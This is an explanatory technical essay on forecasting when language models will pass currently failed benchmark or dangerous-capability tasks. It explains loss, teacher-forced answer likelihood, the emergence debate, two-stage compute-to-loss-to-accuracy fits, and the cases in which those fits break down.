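# Forecasting pass-fail task success from loss and answer-likelihood trends

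## What is being forecast, and why pass-fail scores hide progress

Before releasing a large language model, developers and outside testers run dangerous-capability evaluations on it, which are sets of pass-fail tasks in fields such as hacking or biology. Often every current model fails every task and scores zero, but someone still has to judge whether the next model, with perhaps ten times the training compute, will pass. Some forecasting methods try to predict this from quantities that improve before the score does, chiefly the probability that a model assigns to correct text.

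The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, commits each signatory to sort serious risks into tiers and to estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. Such an estimate is hard to make from scores near zero, which "give no trend to extrapolate", as van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) write in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Their example is Delphi, a series of open models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Delphi models' scores stayed at the noise floor from 3 × 10^18 training operations up to 10^22, a more than three-thousandfold increase in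 compute.

### The quantities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. *Loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. A model that gave the right token 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 at that position; one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. (The unit is the nat, which is what natural logarithms yield.)

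*Answer likelihood* is the probability a model assigns to the whole of a specified correct answer. If the answer has two tokens and the model gives 0.5 to the first and 0.8 to the second, the likelihood is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Evaluators measure it by *teacher forcing*, which means feeding the model the correct answer one token at a time and recording the probability it gives to each next correct token. If the answer is 47 and each digit is a token, the evaluator records the probability of 4, then feeds in the 4 and records the probability of 7, even if the model would have started with 5. Teacher forcing therefore gives a usable number even for a model that has never produced the right answer.

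The *pass rate* is the share of single attempts that succeed, so 3 successes in 200 attempts is a pass rate of 1.5%. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for independent attempts at a task with pass rate p, so a task with a 1% pass rate has a pass@100 of about 63%. The *floor* is the score a model with no ability at the task would get, which is zero on open questions and 25% on four-option multiple choice.

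Forecasters commonly fit power laws to losses and sigmoids to pass rates. Under a *power law*, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. If ten times the compute lowers the loss from 0.50 to 0.40, another ten times lowers it to 0.32. A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the bottom and top. The standard one, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is 2% at z = −4, 50% at z = 0 and 98% at z = 4.

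### An answer of twenty tokens

If a question has only one acceptable answer, which is 20 tokens long, and the model gives each correct token the same probability p, then an attempt succeeds with probability p^20, because all 20 tokens must be right. The per-token loss is −ln p, so this probability equals exp(−20 × loss).

| Probability per token | Loss (nats) | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected passes on a 200-item test |
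|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00000095 | 0.0002 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.0008 | 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.012 | 2.3 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 72 |

The loss falls in every row of the table. The test would probably record no passes in the first two rows, one or two in the third, and 24 in the fourth. But the largest proportional gain in the chance of success comes at the start, with a more than 800-fold increase between 0.5 and 0.7, compared with about tenfold between 0.8 and 0.9. The first model would need about a million attempts to succeed once.

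A zero on such a test is weak evidence about how far off success is. With 200 items, it is compatible (at 95% confidence) with any pass rate up to about 1.5%, which corresponds to a probability per token of up to about 0.81. A model at 0.81 and a model at 0.5 could both score zero, although the first needs only a modest improvement to pass a tenth of the questions and the second needs a much larger one.

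Real tests depart from this arithmetic in several ways. Many questions have more than one acceptable answer. Some tests always take the model's most likely token instead of sampling, so a probability of 0.6 for the correct token at every position is enough to pass every time. Difficulty also varies between questions, which can greatly affect the pass rate. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.5 on the rest, its average loss is 0.35, almost the same as in the second row of the table, but its pass rate is 41% instead of less than 0.1%. Average loss alone therefore doesn't determine the pass rate, and any forecast has to learn the relationship between them from data or assume one.

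### Emergent abilities, and the reply about metrics

Curves like the one in the table's last column drew wide attention in 2022. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected such curves from earlier work and defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted the ability. They plotted eight examples against training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). On a test of short sums and products, scores for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, stayed close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs and then rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA did the same at about 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with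 3 to 5 × 10^23 did far better.

One of the eight, the Word in Context test, shows that scores that stay flat as models grow can still improve with more scale. It tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single worked example, the largest GPT-3 could not beat chance. GPT-3's developers suspected the architecture or the training objective and suggested building a bidirectional model of similar size. Google's PaLM then beat chance with the same general design and about eight times GPT-3's compute, so GPT-3's failure was at least partly due to insufficient scale.

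The compute at which an ability appears is also not fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more parameters and more training compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data and differences in architecture are likely reasons. A forecast in units of compute therefore applies to one training recipe, and a new recipe can produce the ability with less compute.

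They recognized that measurement might be part of the explanation. They noted that exact-match scoring of long answers can make small compounding gains look like a sudden one, and on six tasks they found that loss improved while scores stayed flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because sharp rises also appeared on classification tasks, which don't require long answers, and under metrics that give partial credit.

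A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent jumps in ability mainly to the choice of metric. Their model generalizes the twenty-token arithmetic. Loss per token falls as a power law in model size, exp(−loss) gives the probability p of a correct token, and p^L gives the accuracy on an answer of L tokens. The same outputs can also be scored by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer. The expected distance is roughly L × (1 − p), which changes linearly with p. For the table above, it would be 10, 6, 4, 2 and 1, with no jump. They also blamed test sets too small to register a low pass rate and too few models at the large end of the scale.

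"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the idea in three ways. The first test had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. As the models grew, accuracy jumped on answers of four or five digits, while edit distance on the same outputs improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as expected from p^L. This may be the paper's most useful result for a forecaster, because the pass rate had been above zero all along and the extra questions made it visible without a change of metric.

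Next they examined the published results of BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed signs of emergence on a numerical score. A hand-labelled list of emergent abilities included only 4 metrics, and two of these, exact string match and multiple-choice grade (1 if the correct option gets the highest probability, otherwise 0), accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all tasks used those two metrics, since metrics that scored most of the tasks would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. The results for LaMDA, whose outputs were public, are more telling. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grade, the researchers switched to the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the truth, and the jumps disappeared.

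Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where to their knowledge nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved gradually as they grew, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures rebuilt to within a chosen error. This shows that the choice of metric can create an apparent jump, but not which jumps in language models arose that way. The researchers claim only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that others may be real.

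Wei and colleagues' own list shows the shortage of large models. DeepMind's Gopher family has no model between 1.3 × 10^22 and 5.5 × 10^23 FLOPs, a gap of more than fortyfold. The gap for its successor, Chinchilla, is more than sixtyfold. The well-known rise on MMLU happened inside those gaps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that a steep but smooth sigmoid can look like a break when five models are spread over many orders of magnitude of compute.

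### A smooth curve in hindsight

None of this tells the evaluator when a model will pass. Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance for tasks that large models could already do, and drew the smooth curve through existing results. Wei made this point central to his reply, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that people who ask for a sum want the right answer, 38, and that partial credit for 37 is of little help to them. He thought a smoother metric would matter a great deal if it could be used to predict the pass-fail score in advance, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any could. To settle the question, he suggested using the loss and accuracy of several small models to predict a large model's loss, then converting that prediction into exact-match success. At the time, he wrote, researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with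 roughly a thousandth of its compute, but could not predict other behaviours even from models with half its compute.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to hurdling. An athlete's jump height grows steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre bar goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. We know the height of a hurdle and can measure the jump. Reasoning tasks are harder to forecast because they require many steps to all succeed, and often nobody can list those steps until someone has solved the task. So even a precise forecast of a model's loss may not be enough to predict which new tasks it will solve.

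A continuous metric does not always give a smooth curve. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, as models train. All three stay flat until the loss on training text drops below a certain level, then improve. This is hard to reconcile with the LaMDA result, where the Brier score removed the jump. At least for multiple choice, we can't assume that a continuous metric will improve smoothly, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace much of the difficulty to the probability on wrong options. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps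 but not others.

The evaluator first needs a signal that changes while the score is still at its floor. Suppose, in the twenty-token example, that two models have losses of 0.69 and 0.46, and the second used ten times as much compute. Both score zero on the 200 questions, but the loss has dropped by a third. If it keeps dropping by a third with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 0.21 after two more increases. The evaluator also needs a way to convert the signal into a pass rate. Here exp(−20 × loss) gives a pass rate of about 1.6%, or three passes on the test. Small errors in the trend have a large effect on the forecast. If the loss falls by a quarter each time instead of a third, reaching the same pass rate takes more than six times as much compute. The conversion can also be wrong, as the test with mixed difficulty showed. The evaluator therefore needs to check the forecast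 on models larger than any used in the fit.

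## Fitting the two-stage forecast from compute to loss to accuracy

Forecasters usually meet both needs with a two-stage forecast, which chains two fitted curves. The *loss fit* predicts a model's loss from its training compute, and the *accuracy fit* predicts its score from that loss. Forecasters fit the second curve to models whose loss and score are both known.

### The procedure

The forecaster starts with a model ladder, a set of models that share one training recipe and use increasing amounts of compute. Scaling-law fits typically need this uniformity, according to *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*: the models should have the same architecture and training data and differ only in size and in the amount of training. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public model card for one rung of the Delphi ladder, lists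 6.7 billion parameters and 7.0 billion training tokens, which gives 2.8 × 10^20 floating-point operations. The card rounds this to 3 × 10^20. (Marin is the open research project that built Delphi.)

A fixed compute budget can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on little, but both extremes waste compute. Ladder builders therefore train several sizes at each budget to find the best one, or fix a ratio of tokens to parameters that worked in such a sweep. Other settings also have to change with model size. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that their ordinary ladder improved substantially when they lowered the learning rate, the size of each training update, as models grew. If the larger models in a ladder are badly tuned, the fitted trend will underestimate how well models perform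 at larger scales.

The next step is to use teacher forcing to measure task loss, the loss on the benchmark's correct answers alone. Averaging this loss over each answer's tokens keeps length alone from raising it.

Loss per token works if every model uses the same tokenizer. Otherwise the usual unit is bits per byte, which *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) defines as the negative log-likelihood of the reference answer in bits, divided by its length in bytes. Suppose two models both give the answer "photosynthesis" a total negative log probability of 2.0 nats, but one splits the word into two tokens and the other into four. Their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.5 nats, but both score 0.21 bits per byte because the word is 14 bytes long however it is split.

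The loss fit is a power law with an extra constant:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the *irreducible loss*, which no amount of compute removes. For example, if an answer has several equally good wordings, even an excellent model has to divide its probability among them. A and α describe the part of the loss that compute does remove. With the right E, log(L − E) falls in a straight line against log C, so a bend in the plot suggests a problem with the fit.

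The accuracy fit is a sigmoid whose lower end sits at the floor:

accuracy(L) = F + (M − F) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

F is the floor, M is the highest accuracy the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the two, and k sets the steepness. On a multiple-choice test, the forecaster knows F in advance and should fix it at the guessing rate. Small models' scores scatter around that rate by chance, and a fitted F would follow the scatter. To handle this, Chen and colleagues subtract the guessing rate b from the accuracy and divide by 1 − b, so that guessing counts as zero and a perfect score as one. On a four-option test, an accuracy of 40% becomes 20%.

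Substituting L(C) into the accuracy curve gives an accuracy forecast for any amount of compute. The forecaster then checks it on a larger model that neither fit used. Ideally, the forecaster records the forecast before that model finishes training, because the procedure leaves many choices open, and someone who already knows the result can keep adjusting them until the forecast matches it.

### A worked example

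Take an invented four-option test, with

L(C) = 0.4 + 1.6 · (C/10^18)^(−0.1)

accuracy(L) = 0.25 + 0.7 / (1 + exp(6(L − 1.0)))

| Training compute (FLOP) | Forecast loss (nats) | Forecast accuracy | Effect of a loss error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 2.00 | 25% | less than 0.1 points |
| 10^20 | 1.41 | 31% | about 1.5 points |
| 10^22 | 1.04 | 56% | about 5 points |
| 10^24 | 0.80 | 79% | about 4 points |

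At 10^22 FLOP, the forecast loss is 1.037, which corresponds to an accuracy of 56%. If the true loss is 1.087, the accuracy is 51%, and if it is 0.987, the accuracy is 61%. At 10^18 FLOP, the same error in loss would change accuracy too little to detect on any realistic test.

The reason is the slope of the accuracy curve, which is −k(M − F) · s(1 − s), where s is the share of the climb from floor to ceiling that the model has completed. The product s(1 − s) peaks at 0.25 when s is one half and shrinks towards zero at both ends. Here the steepest slope is 6 × 0.7 × 0.25 = 1.05 per nat, so an error of 0.05 nats in the loss shifts the forecast accuracy by just over 5 points. With k = 12, the shift would be about twice as large. Forecasts are therefore least reliable where the score is climbing fastest. A correct forecast for a model still at the floor proves very little, though, since almost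 any loss would have led to the same score.

Errors in predicted loss also distort estimates of the compute needed to reach a given score. At 10^22 FLOP, a loss error of 0.05 is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of about 2.2. At 10^24 FLOP, the factor is about 3.5, because the loss curve is flatter and the same reduction in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute.

So far the example has assumed that the forecaster knows the true curves. Suppose instead that the forecaster has to fit the loss curve to a ladder that stops at 10^20 FLOP. The formula 2.0 · (C/10^18)^(−0.076), which has no irreducible loss, stays within 0.01 nats of the true curve over the whole ladder. But its loss forecast is 0.04 nats too low at 10^22 FLOP and 0.10 nats too low at 10^24 FLOP, which raises the accuracy forecasts to 61% and 85%.

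The accuracy fit is less reliable than the loss fit. Ladder models at 10^18, 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP would score 25%, 26% and 31%. With 1,000 questions, chance alone moves such scores by about 1.4 points either way, so only the last is clearly above guessing. A sigmoid that levels off at 65%, 0.25 + 0.4/(1 + exp(6.2(L − 1.114))), passes through the same three scores. It predicts 50% at 10^22 and 60% at 10^24, where the original curve predicts 56% and 79%. Determining which curve is right requires models with lower loss and higher accuracy, because a better loss fit can't distinguish between them.

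### Which loss, which checkpoints and whose models

Some forecasters use general loss, measured on ordinary text such as web pages, in place of task loss. Developers record it anyway, and it averages over so many tokens that it has little noise. But two models with the same general loss may perform differently on a particular test, especially if their recipes differ. Chen and colleagues compared 58 checkpoints from eight architectures and found that one type of model, which gained layers partway through training, usually predicted benchmark answers better than its general loss implied. Task loss is closer to what the forecaster cares about, but it is noisier because many benchmarks have only a few hundred or a few thousand short answers.

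The loss fit normally uses only finished models. Many recipes reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which lowers the loss. Delphi's recipe reduces the learning rate to zero over the last fifth of the run. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run will therefore usually have a higher loss than a finished model that used the same compute, and mixing the two would distort the trend. Comparing runs at the same fraction of training can avoid this. *Meta Models* (2026) describes a scaling law with a separate curve for each stage of training, which Marin used for a large run in August 2026.

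Unfinished models are less of a problem for the accuracy fit, which needs only pairs of losses and scores. A single training run can supply dozens of pairs, including some with above-floor scores that the smaller models never reach. However, these pairs are not independent, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model.

If every model in the ladder scores at the floor, the forecaster can borrow models from other developers for the accuracy fit. This works only if a given task loss corresponds to the same accuracy in the borrowed families as in the ladder, which the forecaster can't test until some of the ladder's models leave the floor. The borrowed models must also reach at least as far up the curve as the model being forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a frontier developer, whose next model is meant to go beyond every public base model.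 A frontier developer can still use its own previous generation of models, but those may be at the floor too. Outside models therefore help most with forecasts of abilities that another developer's model already has.

### The forecasts of 2024

Gadre and colleagues (2024) built a testbed of 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three datasets. They wanted a loss fit that also covered *over-training*, which means training a small model on more text than is compute-optimal so that it takes less compute to run. They predicted the loss of two large training runs from experiments that used 300 times less compute. One run trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens, 32 times the compute-optimal amount, and the other trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens.

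The second stage uses general loss and the curve error(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL), where ε is the error rate of a model with no ability. The formula gives accuracy a lower limit but no upper one, and accuracy rises faster and faster as loss falls, so it can describe only the lower half of an S-curve. The forecast of average error over a group of tasks came from experiments with 20 times less compute. Individual tasks were much harder to predict than the average, because errors in opposite directions cancel when scores are pooled. Safety evaluators often care about one particular task, where this cancellation doesn't help.

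Meta's forecast for Llama 3 (2024) extrapolated much further in compute. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) counts 133 runs in Meta's scaling study, at ten compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. Meta used small runs like these to relate compute to the loss on correct answers to ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. It then fitted a sigmoid to predict accuracy from that loss, adding models from the earlier Llama 2 family to cover the upper part of the curve. The flagship model, with 405 billion parameters, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. Meta reported that the forecast only slightly underestimated the flagship's accuracy. The result is encouraging for long extrapolations, but it covers only one benchmark, on which Llama 2 had already made considerable progress.

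Yangyi Chen and colleagues (2024) called their version FLP. It uses finished models for the loss fit and intermediate checkpoints for the accuracy fit. They kept only checkpoints whose scores had risen above the floor, and like Gadre's group they used general loss. Fitted on models of up to 3 billion parameters, FLP predicted the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 5% and a 13-billion-parameter model to within 10%. A later variant feeds separate losses for general text and code into a small neural network to handle changes in the training mixture.

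Bhagia and colleagues (2024) made explicit the idea of forecasting large models from a low-compute ladder of smaller ones. Their ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and used about 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters and were trained on 4 and 5 trillion tokens. They predicted task loss from both parameters and tokens because the targets were heavily over-trained and compute alone would not have determined their parameter and token counts. On MMLU, the chained forecasts were off by 0.7% and 1.3%.

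The prediction errors for both models were at most 2 points on four multiple-choice tasks, but averaged 6.9 points on four others. The same ladder and curves produced both results, so a method's accuracy on one benchmark is weak evidence of its accuracy on another. The tasks that were hardest to predict were often those whose scores fluctuated most, which a forecaster can check on the ladder before trusting the forecast. Shrinking the ladder to save compute also tended to make the predictions worse.

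### Delphi's recorded forecast

The 2024 results did not show how accurate a forecast would be if it were fixed before the large run finished. In 2026, Marin tested this for the fit from compute to loss, using the Delphi suite of 88 runs on web text, code and mathematics. The fit used 81 runs at seven compute budgets, from about 3.3 × 10^18 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, with several model sizes at each budget. The other seven runs were larger and were used to check the forecast: three at 10^21 FLOP, three at 10^22 FLOP, and one at 10^23 FLOP with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens.

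Marin reports that its pre-registered forecast for the largest run, made from models with about 300 times less compute, was within 0.2% of the final loss, or roughly 0.005 nats for a loss between 2 and 3 nats. *Meta Models* puts the team's average error over all seven large runs at 0.018 nats, so the match on the largest run was probably partly luck. That average is still small for such a long extrapolation. A loss law that predicts from parameters and tokens, fitted to the same 81 runs, missed by 0.149 nats on average, about eight times as much. Most of Delphi's success therefore depended on a good choice of curve and fitting procedure.

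The forecast for a later Marin run, also covered in *Meta Models*, went less well. Marin's law for this run fixed the irreducible loss at 1.5. Over 14 evaluations after the researchers froze the forecasts on 25 August 2026, the law was off by 0.058 nats on average. A rival forecast was off by 0.022 nats, but it used the run's first five evaluations as well as the smaller models. The run crashed in September after about 15% of its planned training, so neither forecast of the final loss has been tested. The comparison suggests that updating a forecast with early evaluations from the large run could improve it with little extra work.

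Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a test of short programming problems. This was harder because scores stayed near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, and none of the runs in the loss fit had used that much compute. The team therefore fit accuracy using outside models. The intermediate quantity was the log probability of the answer choices for MMLU, and bits per byte on the correct solution for GSM8K and HumanEval. The reference pool for GSM8K had eleven models. Marin's evaluations include Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and Marin's own earlier 8-billion-parameter model for comparison.

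The model card gives no errors for the three benchmark forecasts. The 0.2% figure is the error in forecasting loss on general text, so it doesn't show how accurate the benchmark forecasts are. A forecast of GSM8K accuracy also depends on how well the fit predicts bits per byte on mathematical solutions and on whether the sigmoid fitted to outside models applies to Delphi. The 10^23 model lies close to the steepest part of that sigmoid. Van Adrichem and colleagues retested the method and found that small errors in bits per byte become large errors in accuracy there.

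### A forecast for models that grow during training

Chen and colleagues report the full procedure and final error for a benchmark forecast. They were studying *model growth*, in which the developer copies some of a model's layers partway through training and then trains the copies separately. They forecast the CORE score of a model that grew from 5 billion to 7.4 billion parameters and used 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the compute of the largest model in the fit. CORE is the average over 22 tasks of the rescaled accuracy described earlier, where zero is guessing and one is perfect.

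They first selected the 17 tasks on which the ordinary ladder's most heavily trained model scored at least 2 points above guessing and scores had tended to rise with training. For each task, they fitted a power law from compute to task loss, with separate curves for ordinary and growing models. They then fitted one sigmoid per task from task loss to accuracy, pooling eight ordinary and seven growing models. This division is sensible because a better recipe lowers the loss at a given amount of compute, so it needs its own loss fit, but the link between an answer's likelihood and the score may well carry over from one recipe to another.

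The average of the 17 predicted scores overestimates the full CORE score because the models do poorly on the other five tasks. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the average by 0.869, a factor they estimated from the same 15 models. The final forecast was 0.3837, and the large model scored 0.3865. Changing the worked examples in the prompts moved the observed score by about 0.0015, so the forecast error was about twice the evaluation noise. Chen and colleagues give no uncertainty range for the forecast.

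The intermediate results support the choice of task loss. The run's general loss was 0.03 nats below its forecast, while the average loss on benchmark answers was within 0.002 nats of its forecast. A forecast based on general loss would have started with a much larger error.

An eightfold extrapolation is short next to Llama 3's or Delphi's, and an average over many tasks is easier to predict than any one of them. The selection of tasks matters more for an evaluator whose models all score zero. Chen and colleagues excluded tasks with scores at chance or without a steady trend, then accounted for them with a single factor that assumes they will keep the same relation to the rest. That works for an average that depends little on them. It doesn't forecast when any one of those five tasks will start to improve, and a dangerous-capability test that every model fails would also have been excluded.

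## When the link from loss to accuracy breaks, and fitting accuracy directly

The accuracy fit assumes that the score improves steadily as loss falls, that the models in the ladder already show part of this improvement, and that the larger model will follow the same curve. On some benchmarks, at least one of these assumptions fails. Some forecasters therefore leave out loss and fit accuracy directly as a function of compute.

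### A ladder stuck at the floor

Suppose three ladder models have task losses of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.85 nats, and each fails all 1,000 questions on an open-answer test. A sigmoid with a steepness of 20 and a midpoint at a loss of 0.5 fits these results, because it predicts about one pass in 1,000 even for the best model. A sigmoid with the same steepness and a midpoint at 0.2 also fits. For a model with a loss of 0.5, the first curve predicts a pass rate of 50% and the second about 0.2%.

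A fitting program will still return one curve. If every score is zero, the best fit is a flat line at zero. If one of the larger models happened to pass a few questions, the best fit may be a curve that rises steeply just beyond the largest model.

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran into the first problem when they retested the two-stage method on Delphi and GSM8K. They used one model at each of ten compute budgets, with bits per byte on the worked solutions as the intermediate loss. When they fitted both curves to the smaller models, the forecast was essentially a flat line at zero, but the largest model scored about 26%. The forecast error stayed between 16 and 24 points as they varied the number of models in the fit.

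They saw the second problem with Qwen2.5, a family of released chat models, on the AIME mathematics competition. A sigmoid fitted to the scores of the two smallest models predicted nearly 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. That fit related accuracy directly to model size, so leaving out loss doesn't solve the problem. A forecaster can detect the problem by refitting the curve with one ladder model left out at a time. If the forecast varies widely, the scores aren't constraining the curve.

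Van Adrichem and colleagues got a good sigmoid fit from bits per byte to accuracy once they added the eleven reference models from other developers that Marin had used. But when they held out enough of the larger Delphi models, the curve from compute to bits per byte became inaccurate, and the accuracy forecasts were still poor.

Marin's 0.2% error for the same large model was for loss on general text, so it doesn't contradict this. Suppose accuracy rises along a sigmoid from 10% to 50% while bits per byte falls by a tenth. For a model near 26% accuracy, a 0.2% error in bits per byte would shift the accuracy forecast by less than one percentage point, while a 2% error would shift it by more than 8 points.

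Errors of that size are easy to make. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured bits per byte on the same ten models as Marin, but with a somewhat different problem set and different prompts. Their values differed from Marin's by 0.84% on average and 2.09% at most. Even the average difference is about four times Marin's error on general loss.

The first stage can also fail on chat models, which developers train further after the initial training on text. Van Adrichem and colleagues examined four chat-model families and found that bits per byte followed model size much less cleanly than in Delphi. In three of the families, the fitted irreducible loss was zero, the lowest value the fit allowed, which means there were too few models to determine it. The researchers concluded that the two-stage method was infeasible for these four families. This matters for safety evaluators because they mostly test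 models that have had this further training.

### A threshold in loss

Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, describe a sharper kind of floor. They found the loss threshold already described for MMLU and C-Eval on GSM8K and a Chinese version of GSM8K too, and it didn't depend on the model's size or on how much text it had seen. They therefore define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. With scores rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, they write

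score(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where η is the threshold and f(L) increases as the loss falls.

A sigmoid never quite reaches its floor, so in principle a forecaster can detect the start of the rise by adding more test questions. Under Du's formula, there is no rise to detect above the threshold, however long the test. Scores at the floor don't show which description is right.

If the threshold η is known, however, a loss forecast can predict when the score will start to rise. Du and colleagues calculate that this happens at a model size of N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α), where L∞ is the irreducible loss and N₀ and α come from a power law relating loss to model size. The same calculation works with compute. With the invented loss curve from the worked example, 0.4 + 1.6 · (C/10^18)^(−0.1), and a threshold of 1.2, the score starts to rise at about 10^21 FLOP. If the threshold is really 1.15,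 the rise starts at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so an error of 0.05 in the threshold changes the predicted compute by nearly a factor of two.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in toy models that had to recall and continue sequences from earlier in the input. Larger models learned to do this after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes acquired each ability at about the same loss. One ability appeared at a loss of about 0.065 in every model, and another at slightly above 0.1. The exception was the smallest model, which on one measure acquired an ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

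A forecaster cannot measure a threshold until some model has crossed it. A threshold measured on one developer's models may also not apply to another's, because competing developers rarely train on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities across different sizes, architectures and even tokenizers, provided that the training data are the same.

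### Tasks without a steady trend

Some tasks have scores well above the floor but no regular relationship with loss. To find out how common this is, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, sorted the 46 tasks in Gadre's 104-model testbed by how the score changed with general loss. On 18 tasks (39%), the score closely followed a linear law, meaning that it formed a nearly straight line when plotted against a transformed loss, such as the exponential of the loss.

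The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, scores got worse as loss improved, and on others they changed direction partway. Some tasks were very noisy and some showed no trend. In the last group, which the paper calls "breakthrough", scores fit a sigmoid better than a straight line.

Lourie and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another reader of the same plots might sort the borderline tasks differently. The 39% is also not a success rate for two-stage forecasts in general, because those normally use a sigmoid, and Lourie and colleagues counted the tasks that suit a sigmoid as failures. They did this because sigmoids are difficult to extrapolate. That objection is fair if the ladder has only reached the bottom of the curve, but much less so if it has reached the middle.

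The 39% figure also comes from a single testbed whose largest model had 6.9 billion parameters. A task that models of this size can't yet do will appear to show no trend, even if larger models later improve on it. The figure is also based on general loss, while many two-stage forecasts use task loss. It is best read as the share of tasks on which the simplest law worked for one set of fairly small models.

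A sigmoid cannot fit scores that change direction, because it can only rise or only fall. If scores fall over the first half of a ladder and recover over the second, a curve fitted to the first half predicts further decline. A curve fitted to all the models runs through the middle and misses both ends. A forecaster can check for this by seeing whether the largest few models all lie on the same side of the curve. If they do, the forecast for a still larger model will probably err in the same direction.

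Sometimes the link breaks because the test or the ladder is faulty. Lourie and colleagues left out the SIQA test because the evaluation software used for at least some of Gadre's experiments contained wrong answers for it, so a curve fitted to those scores would have meant little.

Poor tuning can also hide a trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings it tried at each scale. It couldn't estimate the law reliably with 4 or 16 combinations. The law was clear with 64 but extrapolated poorly, and was accurate only with 256. Larger models were much less sensitive to their settings. A forecaster with a ladder of very small models should therefore consider bad tuning before concluding that a task is unpredictable.

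### Changes in data or test setup

Even a regular curve may apply only to the conditions in which the forecaster measured it. Researchers compare models with different training data by their loss on a common validation text, and the choice of text can change the result. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, the two groups followed the same curve when the validation text came from C4. When the validation text was computer code, the C4 models seemed to score much better, even at a higher loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, switching from C4 to code reversed which group looked better.

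Both comparisons used the same models and test scores, and only the horizontal axis differed. Task loss avoids the choice of validation text because it is measured on the benchmark's own answers.

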